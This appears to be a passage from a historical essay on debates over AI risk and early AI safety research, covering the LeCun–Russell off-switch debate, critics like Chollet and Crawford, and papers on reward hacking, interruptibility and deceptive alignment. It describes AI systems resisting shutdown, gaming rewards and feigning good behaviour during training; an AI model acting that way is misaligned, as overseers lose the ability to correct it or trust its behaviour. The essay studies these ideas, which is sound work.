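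The people LeCun and Zador were criticising agreed with much of this. Yudkowsky had made the same point about evolution in 2001, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. The two sides disagreed about Omohundro's argument that a machine with a harmless goal may still have a reason to stay switched on, but the article did not discuss that argument.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and a reader named Elliot Olds asked him why he had never answered that argument. Russell joined in, followed by Yoshua Bengio, Zador and others. A transcript of the exchange is titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

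Russell described a very simple decision problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, there is some chance that a human will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 point, and that the chance of being switched off is $p$. Then the expected rewards are

$$\text{leave the human alone: } 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{press the button first: } 1$$

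If $p$ is above zero, the robot does better by pressing the button, even though nobody gave it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He listed several protections:

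- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Engineers would put safeguards into the objective from the start.
- They would also be able to add new terms later, much as parents and lawmakers correct people's behaviour.
- Even a superintelligent machine is a physical object that people can attack. A virus has almost no intelligence and can kill a human.
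- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The point about finished tasks holds for a single cup of coffee but not for a robot that has to bring coffee every morning. The claim about specialised machines also needs more support than LeCun gave it. A chess program beats a general-purpose system at chess because both have to play by the same rules, but two machines fighting in the real world would not have to.

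Zador questioned the simple model. He argued that a real robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from robots built to protect people, so attacking might be a bad plan. If the robot was too powerful for retaliation to matter, it could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to solving $X+Y=4$ with $X=642$ and $Y=-638$, a correct answer that no one would expect. Russell replied that his claim was only about the problem as he had defined it. He added that a robot that stops anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid.

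Safeguards are difficult to design because engineers have to anticipate what the robot might do. Suppose they subtract $H$ points whenever the robot disables a human. It will leave the button alone as long as $H$ is greater than $p$, so a small penalty is enough if the chance of being switched off is 1%. But the robot still gains from any other way of making a shutdown less likely that the engineers didn't think to penalise, such as locking the kitchen door. LeCun compared building AI without safeguards to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid, but engineers know in advance what a car's brakes have to do.

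LeCun offered Facebook as an example of how people correct mistakes. It had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell said this proved his point, because a company full of experts had still given the wrong objective to a system that was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people.

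The example supports both of them. It shows that capable engineers choose bad objectives, which LeCun had said they would have to be stupid to do, but also that they can notice and change them. The click-maximising program did nothing to stop the engineers. LeCun expected future machines to be just as easy to correct, since people can edit a machine's objective directly, which they can't do with a human being. Omohundro had argued that a capable machine would have a reason to protect its objective from this kind of editing, and MIRI's researchers had tried, without much success, to design one that wouldn't resist it.

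Francesca Rossi, another participant and an AI researcher who works on ethics, agreed that nobody had solved value alignment but expected a combination of logic and machine learning to bring a solution closer. Bengio thought the danger would increase as machines and organisations became more powerful, because mistakes would do more damage and leave less time to correct them. He also worried that one greedy or careless person might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build a safe one. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with everybody's life.

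LeCun eventually conceded that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine that was both too powerful and impossible to correct. He also pointed out that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could find new ways to pursue an objective in the real world. Existing systems learned in advance and then carried out their task without regard to the objective. He thought that until someone had such a design, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels".

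Russell answered that researchers could see the problem without knowing the design. If engineers keep building machines that pursue a fixed objective, and keep making them better at it, he argued, errors in the objective will become more dangerous however the machines work. He wanted researchers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want instead. Bengio liked the approach but thought the problem called for research rather than panic.

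Pinker trusted safeguards for a more general reason, the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell replied that such a culture consists of people who point out what could go wrong, so it is a strange reason for not doing so.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might, but argued that it would carry on if its goal gave it no reason to stop.

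In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, a later reader of the transcript thought the debate was historically important but doubted that anyone had changed their mind much. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio but found both sides confused. The debate did at least get LeCun to answer the argument he had not addressed before.

### Can intelligence explode?

Chollet, a Google engineer who created the popular deep-learning library Keras, attacked a different premise, arguing in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet described the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He added that the current limit on people's intelligence is their environment, and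 that most of that intelligence is outside their heads, in their civilisation.

Suppose an AI doubles the speed of its own reasoning while waiting for the results of an experiment. The experiment still takes as long as before. In Chollet's view, this is the usual situation, so improving reasoning alone brings smaller and smaller gains. In Bostrom's formula, this means that the difficulty of further improvement rises quickly and growth never becomes explosive.

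*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a journal article, similarly distinguished intelligence, meaning an individual's mental capacity, from "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that also depends on tools. Human brains have changed little in recorded history, but people can now cure diseases and fly to the moon. So a large increase in ability need not come from better brains.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and readers of LessWrong criticised Chollet's essay in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*. Several of their objections concerned the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet took this to mean that intelligence must always be specialised. One critic answered that the average includes universes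 in which everything happens at random and no amount of thinking helps. A machine only has to outperform people in this universe, and the theorem does not rule that out. Another noted that humans and animals are already much more general than Chollet's argument suggests.

The theorem is a weak part of Chollet's case. His point about the environment is stronger, but it doesn't show that brains are unimportant. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child but still won't learn algebra. Russell also used chimpanzees to answer a related argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who thought "smarter than humans" was meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but people still decide whether chimpanzees survive.

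Chollet may therefore have been right that intelligence won't explode, but the basic argument for the danger never depended on an explosion. His argument doesn't show that machines can't greatly surpass people, since an AI could share in human civilisation by reading its books and using its laboratories, and could run many copies of itself.

### A distraction from present harms

Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studies the social effects of AI, wrote a 2016 opinion piece in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence a distraction from discrimination that engineers were already building into their systems. One of her examples was software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. ProPublica had found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk twice as often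 as white ones, and white defendants as low-risk twice as often as black ones. The company that sold the software kept its formulas secret.

She also argued that the distraction arose because affluent white men dominated public discussion of AI. In her view, the worst thing they could imagine was a machine that might become an "apex predator" and threaten them too, while people who faced discrimination were already under threat.

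Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) accepted that many present problems needed attention, such as Google showing women fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs than men, but replied that such arguments "do not go to the heart" of what Bostrom feared. This is true, but Crawford could have accepted it because her objection was about priorities. Her objection would fail only if the future danger was serious enough to deserve the attention it got, or if that attention did not reduce work on present harms.

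The effect on funding is easier to check than the effect on public attention. The worry had attracted "millions of dollars", as Crawford wrote, but Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2016 was only $6.6 million, much of it from donors specifically interested in existential risk. There is little reason to think these donors would otherwise have paid for audits of court software. As for public attention, newspaper stories illustrated with the Terminator leave less space for stories about bail. LeCun and Zador also complained about distraction, though they were concerned about war and unemployment.

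Over the following years, the two concerns became separate research communities with their own meetings. The main AI ethics conferences, now known as AIES and FAccT, began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from these conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, and the safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Both sets raised concerns about transparency, reproducible research and weak governance.

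Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the AI safety and AI ethics communities deal with each other. Some people try to discredit the other side, some refuse to discuss the disagreement, and some attend the same events but divide up the topics and never argue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the fourth, in which researchers state their differences openly and work together on shared problems. Their comparison probably makes the two fields look further apart than they are, because they took the ethics papers from two specialised conferences and most of the safety papers from a list of laboratories and individuals.

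Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and built a network that links any two researchers who have co-written a paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

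The gap is real, but that last comparison suggests it is moderate. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the communities. The figure was still 52.9% after the labels were shuffled, so most of the effect comes from the shape of the network rather than from any split between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The study doesn't cover who reads or cites whom, and it begins in 2020, so it describes the division that followed Crawford's article but doesn't show what caused it.

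According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers complain that long-term fears postpone justice for people whom AI harms now, while safety researchers complain that demands for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

### Did the two camps really disagree?

Alexander thought the press had invented much of the controversy. In May 2015 he published a list of AI researchers who had made strong statements about a coming singularity or the risks of superintelligence. He included only full professors with many citations and respected scientists in industry, and found ten living people:

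| Researcher | Known for | View that Alexander quotes or describes |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Standard AI textbook | Control will become central to AI, as containment is to fusion research |
| David McAllester | Machine learning, reasoning | Self-improving machines are inevitable and could be "incredibly dangerous" |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and are their rightful heirs |
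| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | Careful preparation might avert disaster |
| Steve Omohundro | Machine learning and vision | Advanced AI will have dangerous drives unless people design against them |
| Murray Shanahan | Cognitive robotics | Superintelligence is both a threat and an opportunity |
| Marcus Hutter | Theory of ideal agents | A singularity may come this century, and individual lives may lose value |
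| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning | Future AIs "will not be under our control" |
| Andrew Davison | Robot vision | Scientists and the public should be discussing superhuman AI |

Alexander added Turing and Good, who were dead. The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher took superintelligence seriously, but it can't show how common the view was, because Alexander went looking for people who held it. The people on it also wanted different things. Moravec welcomed the robots, while Sutton thought it inevitable that ordinary humans would become less important and wanted institutions to make the change go well. Perhaps half of the ten supported MIRI's research.

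One commenter compared AI researchers to the surprisingly many astrophysicists who expect to find microbes on Mars, since people who believe in human-level AI are more likely to go into AI. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another commenter answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy. The exchange shows why lists of famous names were a poor way to decide the question, though neither reply settles anything about AI.

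Alexander didn't want his case to depend on the list. He argued that the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and that the leading worriers agreed with both. He said both sides also thought that a few bright people should work on the problem and that nobody should panic. The worriers did not generally expect human-level AI any sooner than the sceptics did, so he concluded that the two sides disagreed about when people should start preparing.

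Alexander had good quotations showing how much the two camps agreed on. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Horvitz had said the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Ng's remark about committees and Etzioni's comments to Inverse, both made after Alexander's post, also fit its description. In 2015, someone could have written a statement that Russell, LeCun and Horvitz could all sign.

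But LeCun and Russell agreed on a first step for very different reasons. LeCun recommended a little caution because he thought accidents were unlikely and easy to fix. Russell recommended research because he thought the field's normal way of building machines would lead to disaster if it succeeded, and that researchers would have to replace it. In 2019 LeCun told Russell that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that oil companies had helped to cause climate change without designing it as a threat. They disagreed about how the world works, and this affects how many people should study the problem and how soon they must finish.

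Alexander's argument fits the other critics even less well. Chollet denied that an intelligence explosion could happen, so his disagreement with Bostrom was not about when to start preparing for one. Ng doubted that the few bright people could achieve anything. Crawford thought the wrong people were choosing which dangers mattered, and she would probably not have been satisfied to hear that only a few researchers were working on superintelligence. Alexander admitted to "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly to act. He attributed them mostly to disagreement over whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to prepare once it had started, and complained that few AI researchers with opinions seemed to understand that possibility.

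The worriers' tone did not help them persuade other researchers. Russell described much of the criticism as "denial", and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, went further. His paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compared scepticism about AI risk with scepticism about other scientific findings and proposed ways to reduce it among AI researchers. The comparison is unfair to people like Ng and LeCun, because someone who denies a well-established finding rejects existing evidence, whereas in 2019 nobody had observed a machine of the kind Bostrom feared.

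## How did safety become a subject within machine learning?

Many of the people in this dispute had already met at a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the first weekend of January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others, organized the conference. It barred journalists and didn't allow anyone to repeat a speaker's remarks without permission.

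Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included the three founders of DeepMind, the textbook authors Russell and Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, whose AAAI panel had played down loss of control in 2009. Much of the programme dealt with jobs, law and how to build human-level AI, but a Sunday session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" featured talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and a panel that included Yudkowsky, Vinge and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

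### A letter that sceptics could sign

The conference led to an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The part that appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* refers to enjoying AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter didn't mention superintelligence or extinction, or call for anyone to slow down.

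Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could therefore sign, since every engineer wants a machine to do what its users want. More than 8,000 people signed. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that they included leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The signatures show that the subject had become respectable, but not how many signatories shared Bostrom's fears.

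A longer document went with the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then sorted the technical work under four headings:

- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can I keep outsiders from tampering with it?
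- Control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

Their example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner that gets credit for the amount of dirt it picks up, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again.

Russell and colleagues turned to machines that surpass people only in the second half of the paper, using the same four headings. Verification covered the Löbian obstacle, security covered the problem of keeping an AI in a sealed container, and control covered Omohundro's argument about shutdown and MIRI's work on corrigible systems. They also quoted the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. They argued that a non-negligible chance of building such machines was enough to justify the research, and compared its cost to that of insuring a house against fire.

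This arrangement presented MIRI's problems as an extension of ordinary engineering, which made them easier to accept but also hid a disagreement. MIRI's researchers thought that a machine able to resist correction would need a new theory, while a reader of the document could easily conclude that improving existing methods would be enough.

### Musk's $10 million

Musk said the signatures had persuaded him to pay for research, and he promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Kumar quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." In July 2015 the institute chose 37 projects from roughly 300 applications and awarded them about $7 million for up to three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this.

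The biggest grant was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), the same amount that Brundage reported for Bostrom's new centre. Benya Fallenstein of MIRI received money to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced a smaller grant of $49,310, which, with a little more from FHI, was enough to fund one part-time researcher. But many recipients were established academics from outside the community. Manuela Veloso, a former president of AAAI, would work on machines that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, its president at the time, would study how a learning system can notice when it meets a situation its designers never thought of. Others had projects on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI.

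The grants came to about $2.3 million a year over three years, slightly more than MIRI and FHI were then spending combined. For the first time, a computer science professor could get a grant for work labeled AI safety without joining either institute. Because the letter was worded broadly, some of the money went to problems that had little to do with losing control of machines.

The argument continued after the grants. In December 2015, several of the people involved spoke together at the main machine-learning conference, then called NIPS. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reports that Ng compared worries about human-level AI to worries about travel to Alpha Centauri, and that LeCun saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Legg thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted to start early. In Conn's account, the speakers disagreed mostly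 about when to begin, and even Ng was glad somebody was working on the ethics of AI. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in finding agreement, but Ng said much the same elsewhere.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley

The AI safety community had known DeepMind's founders from the beginning. Demis Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, the year they started the company, and through it they met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Tallinn also invested. FHI and DeepMind later built on these ties when they wrote papers together.

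OpenAI was launched in the same week as the NIPS debate, with $1 billion in pledges. Musk and Altman, who launched it, had both recommended *Superintelligence*, and Ilya Sutskever, its first research director, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. People who feared superhuman AI had now helped start two of the companies that tried hardest to build it.

In 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Doctoral students could now write theses on controlling AI under one of the field's best-known professors. Researchers also moved between institutions. In June 2016 Dario Amodei was at Google and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, and a year later both were at OpenAI. Jan Leike went from FHI to DeepMind. Even so, the companies had only a handful of safety researchers.

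The Future of Life Institute held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, the site that Horvitz and Selman had chosen for their panel. The participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. Unlike the 2015 letter, the Asilomar principles mention superintelligence and existential risk. One of them calls for planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Sceptics could accept that too, since it requires almost no planning from someone who thinks the expected impact is close to zero.

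### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave machine-learning researchers specific safety problems to work on. Four of its six co-authors (Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Christiano) knew MIRI's approach well and chose a different one. That same year, they advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI's papers.

Instead of asking how an ideal reasoner should behave, they asked how existing kinds of learning system go wrong. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Talk of superintelligent agents with the wrong goals, they wrote, was unnecessary for discussing accidents and could lead to speculation that lacked precision. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

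1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
2. **Reward hacking.** The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it shuts its eyes.
3. **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to check every decision, yet the robot must learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones.
4. **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
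5. **Distributional shift.** The robot learned its job in a factory, and in an office it uses chemicals that are far too harsh.

The vase seems easy to protect: subtract points when the robot breaks it. But a building contains thousands of things that a robot could damage, and no engineer can list them all. One might penalise change in general. Let $R$ be the reward for cleaning, $s_0$ the state of the room at the start, $s_t$ its state now, and $d$ some measure of the difference between them. The robot would then try to maximise

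$$R-\lambda\,d(s_t,s_0)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Unfortunately, this robot will also try to stop people from moving the chairs, because the formula counts every change, whoever makes it. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a bad standard for a robot that is holding a heavy box. They also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. The usual measure of influence treats a button that cuts the power to a million homes as a single yes-or-no choice, so it would count for very little. Such a penalty could even give the robot a reason to smash the vase now, since it would then no longer have the power to break it later.

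Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with the evolved circuit that became a radio, an example Soares and Fallenstein had used to argue for theory. Amodei and colleagues instead wanted people to build test environments in which cheating is possible and find out which learning methods resist it. Among other experiments, they proposed a test for side effects in which a program would push a block through a room full of vases, placed differently each time, to see whether it learned to avoid them without being told to.

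Others took up the suggestions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In one, a program has to cross a room without changing it irreversibly. The paper also reports that inverse reward design, in which a program treats its reward function as incomplete, avoided some side effects.

The list leaves out much of what had worried MIRI and FHI, including an intelligence explosion and a race between projects. Machines that deceive their makers come up only in a remark that a very capable program might notice a tripwire and avoid it. Amodei and colleagues discussed MIRI and FHI briefly under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own. They listed privacy, fairness, deliberate misuse and transparency as related subjects for others to study. According to *The Ethics of Advanced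 AI Assistants* (2024), a later survey defined the field more broadly, adding monitoring and effects on society.

These omissions were probably necessary. A researcher could work on any of the five problems without having an opinion on Bostrom, and could publish the result at an ordinary conference. But a fix that works for a weak robot may depend on its weakness. If the robot doesn't hide its messes because it isn't clever enough, its makers can't learn from a test what a cleverer robot would do.

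### Two ways to keep the off switch

In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published "Safely Interruptible Agents", about what a machine learns when people keep stopping it. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from the yard and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner stops the robot in the yard and brings it back, so it earns nothing. If the robot judges each choice by the points it has earned on average, going to the yard is worth only 5, so it learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

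Some learning methods don't have this fault. Q-learning, a standard one, values a choice by the best action that will be available next, even if the robot doesn't end up taking that action. In a simplified form, the rule is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the robot's estimate of what action $a$ is worth in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The best action in the yard is still to pick up a box, which is worth 10 points, so the robot keeps valuing the yard at 10 points however often its owner steps in.

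According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that methods of this type still learn the best behaviour for the given reward if there are some limits on how often people interrupt. In the example, the limits matter because the robot must complete a few trips to learn that trips are worth 10 points.

Engineers already used Q-learning, so this result was much closer to practice than MIRI's theorems. But if the reward is wrong, the robot will still learn the wrong behaviour, as if nobody had interfered. It treats the owner's intervention as an external event and doesn't infer why she stopped it.

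Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who worked with Russell at Berkeley, wanted a robot that would take the hint. Their robot tries to maximise what is good for its owner, but it isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind that is worth $U$ to the owner, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, which gives $U$
- switch itself off, which gives 0
- tell the owner its plan and wait, so that she can allow it or press the off switch

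Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan would bring her 10 points and a 40% chance that it would cost her 10. Acting at once is then worth 2 points on average. If it waits, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which is worth 6 points. In general, if the owner always chooses what is best for her, waiting gives $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the robot's beliefs, and

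$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Waiting is never worse than either alternative, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. Armstrong's utility indifference had, at best, left a machine with no preference about its off switch, whereas this robot has a reason to keep the switch working. Russell had this kind of machine in mind when he told LeCun in 2019 that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want.

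The argument is weaker when owners make mistakes. In the example, if the owner decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-10e$ points, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 40%. If it is 95% sure that its plan is good, it should wait only if $e$ is below 5%. The robot defers to people only while it estimates that they are less likely to be wrong than it is. That can be sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine will ignore an adult for the same reason.

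Designers can't solve this by making the robot very unsure of everything, because it would then be useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between uncertainty and usefulness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also acknowledged that their robot could learn about its owner's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

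### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The Berkeley game doesn't explain how a machine could learn what people want in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tried to get machines to do so, using real people and the learning methods of the day. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, wrote the paper together.

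They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and repeats whatever earns reward. Usually an engineer writes the formula for the reward. In this case the program learned it from people, in three steps that ran side by side:

1. The program tries to get as much of the predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches two short clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
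3. A second neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit the choices people have made so far.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula from statistics, similar to the one behind chess ratings. If the second network gives the two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A 2-point lead means an 88% chance. To save people's time, Christiano and colleagues trained several such networks and asked mainly about pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed.

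Their best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. Backflips have no official score, so the evidence of success is a video.

They also ran stricter tests. On eight standard tasks with simulated robots, they hid the real score from the program and used 700 human comparisons instead, mostly from hired workers who knew nothing about the method. The program did nearly as well as one that could see the score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In a driving game it beat the ordinary method, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of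 that game are confusing. Each result with human judges came from a single run, so luck may have played a part.

One failure was a real case of reward hacking. In some tests, the researchers replaced the human judges with automatic comparisons based on the game's real score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The second network had captured only part of the real reward, and the program maximised that part. The researchers fixed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the program's behaviour changed.

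This was progress on the problem in Wiener's bottle factory, because nobody has to state the whole purpose in advance. But the method only works if people can tell good behaviour from bad. Two-second clips wouldn't help anyone judge the example in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, a cancer cure written as a DNA sequence. The program also learns what its judges approve of, which may differ from what is good for them.

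The method soon became a normal part of machine learning. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) covers it as one of several ways people can guide a learning program. After 2020, companies used it to train chatbots.

### What came from MIRI and FHI

The new researchers worked on many of the same problems as the older group but used few of its methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and MIRI's paper on corrigibility. Amodei and colleagues cited Armstrong's work on machines that have little impact, and suggested tripwires, which Bostrom had also discussed. Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom on the gap between human values and machine objectives, which they gave as a reason for their work.

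Most of the tools came from outside safety research. Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings since at least 2011. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goals from their behavior, goes back to Russell's work in the late 1990s and a 2000 paper he wrote with Andrew Ng. Ng compared the danger from AI to overpopulation on Mars, but the technique he helped invent became one of the main ones that safety researchers hoped to use against it.

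Machine learning researchers hardly used MIRI's mathematics. The three technical papers don't use logical induction, cooperation by proof or the work on trusting a successor. The papers also don't accept MIRI's view that people need a theory of ideal reasoning before they can make a powerful machine safe. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, his proposal for whose wishes a machine should follow, had no successor either. The off-switch game has only one human, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that MIRI's own technical agenda doesn't directly deal with machines that serve several people.

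### Goals that nobody chose

One idea from MIRI's side did reach machine learning at the end of the decade. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), based on research MIRI supported, argued that engineers could choose exactly the right training objective and still end up with a machine that pursues something else.

Training is a search in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a neural network and keeps the changes that improve its score. The resulting network may be a collection of habits, or it may itself search for plans to reach some goal. Hubinger and colleagues called the second kind a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". Like Soares and Fallenstein before them, they used the example of people, whom evolution selected for passing on their genes but who may decide not to have children.

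Nobody writes a network's goal directly, and training only ensures that the goal led to good scores in the situations that came up. Suppose a program learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same score, so in a maze with a blue door and a red box, the program may walk skilfully to the box. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that matches what people want, from inner alignment, which means getting the network to adopt that objective. Christiano and colleagues had worked on outer alignment, but even if their method produced a perfect reward for reaching doors, the program could still end up looking for red things.

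A more capable network might also work out that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a robot that has five turns on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. They can change it only during the first two turns. If it goes to B at once, they will correct it, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on the first two turns, it can go to B on the other three, so it behaves well until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues called this "deceptive alignment" and thought it required the network to have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, to know that training is selecting for a different goal, and to expect the selection to stop.

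Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Hubinger and colleagues explained in 2019 how ordinary training could produce such a system without anyone intending it. Their argument also undermines some obvious remedies, because the system would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Trainers could try to inspect the network's goal directly, but Hubinger and colleagues thought the available methods were too limited.

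The argument rests on several guesses. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network which searches for plans will have a coherent goal, and said this needed more study. They admitted that people understood very little about when training produces such networks, and they distinguished whether their three conditions were possible from whether they were likely. Researchers could already test the maze example by changing the colour of the doors, but the only example of deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues called hypothetical, was the imaginary robot on its grid.

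## What changed attitudes after 2020?

In 2019 LeCun told Russell that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that finds its own ways to reach a goal. By 2026 several companies were selling such machines, and some had broken into other people's computers. Researchers who publicly changed their minds between those years mostly cite the machines themselves as the reason. Critics give more weight to donors' money and to AI companies' financial interest in seeming powerful.

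### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

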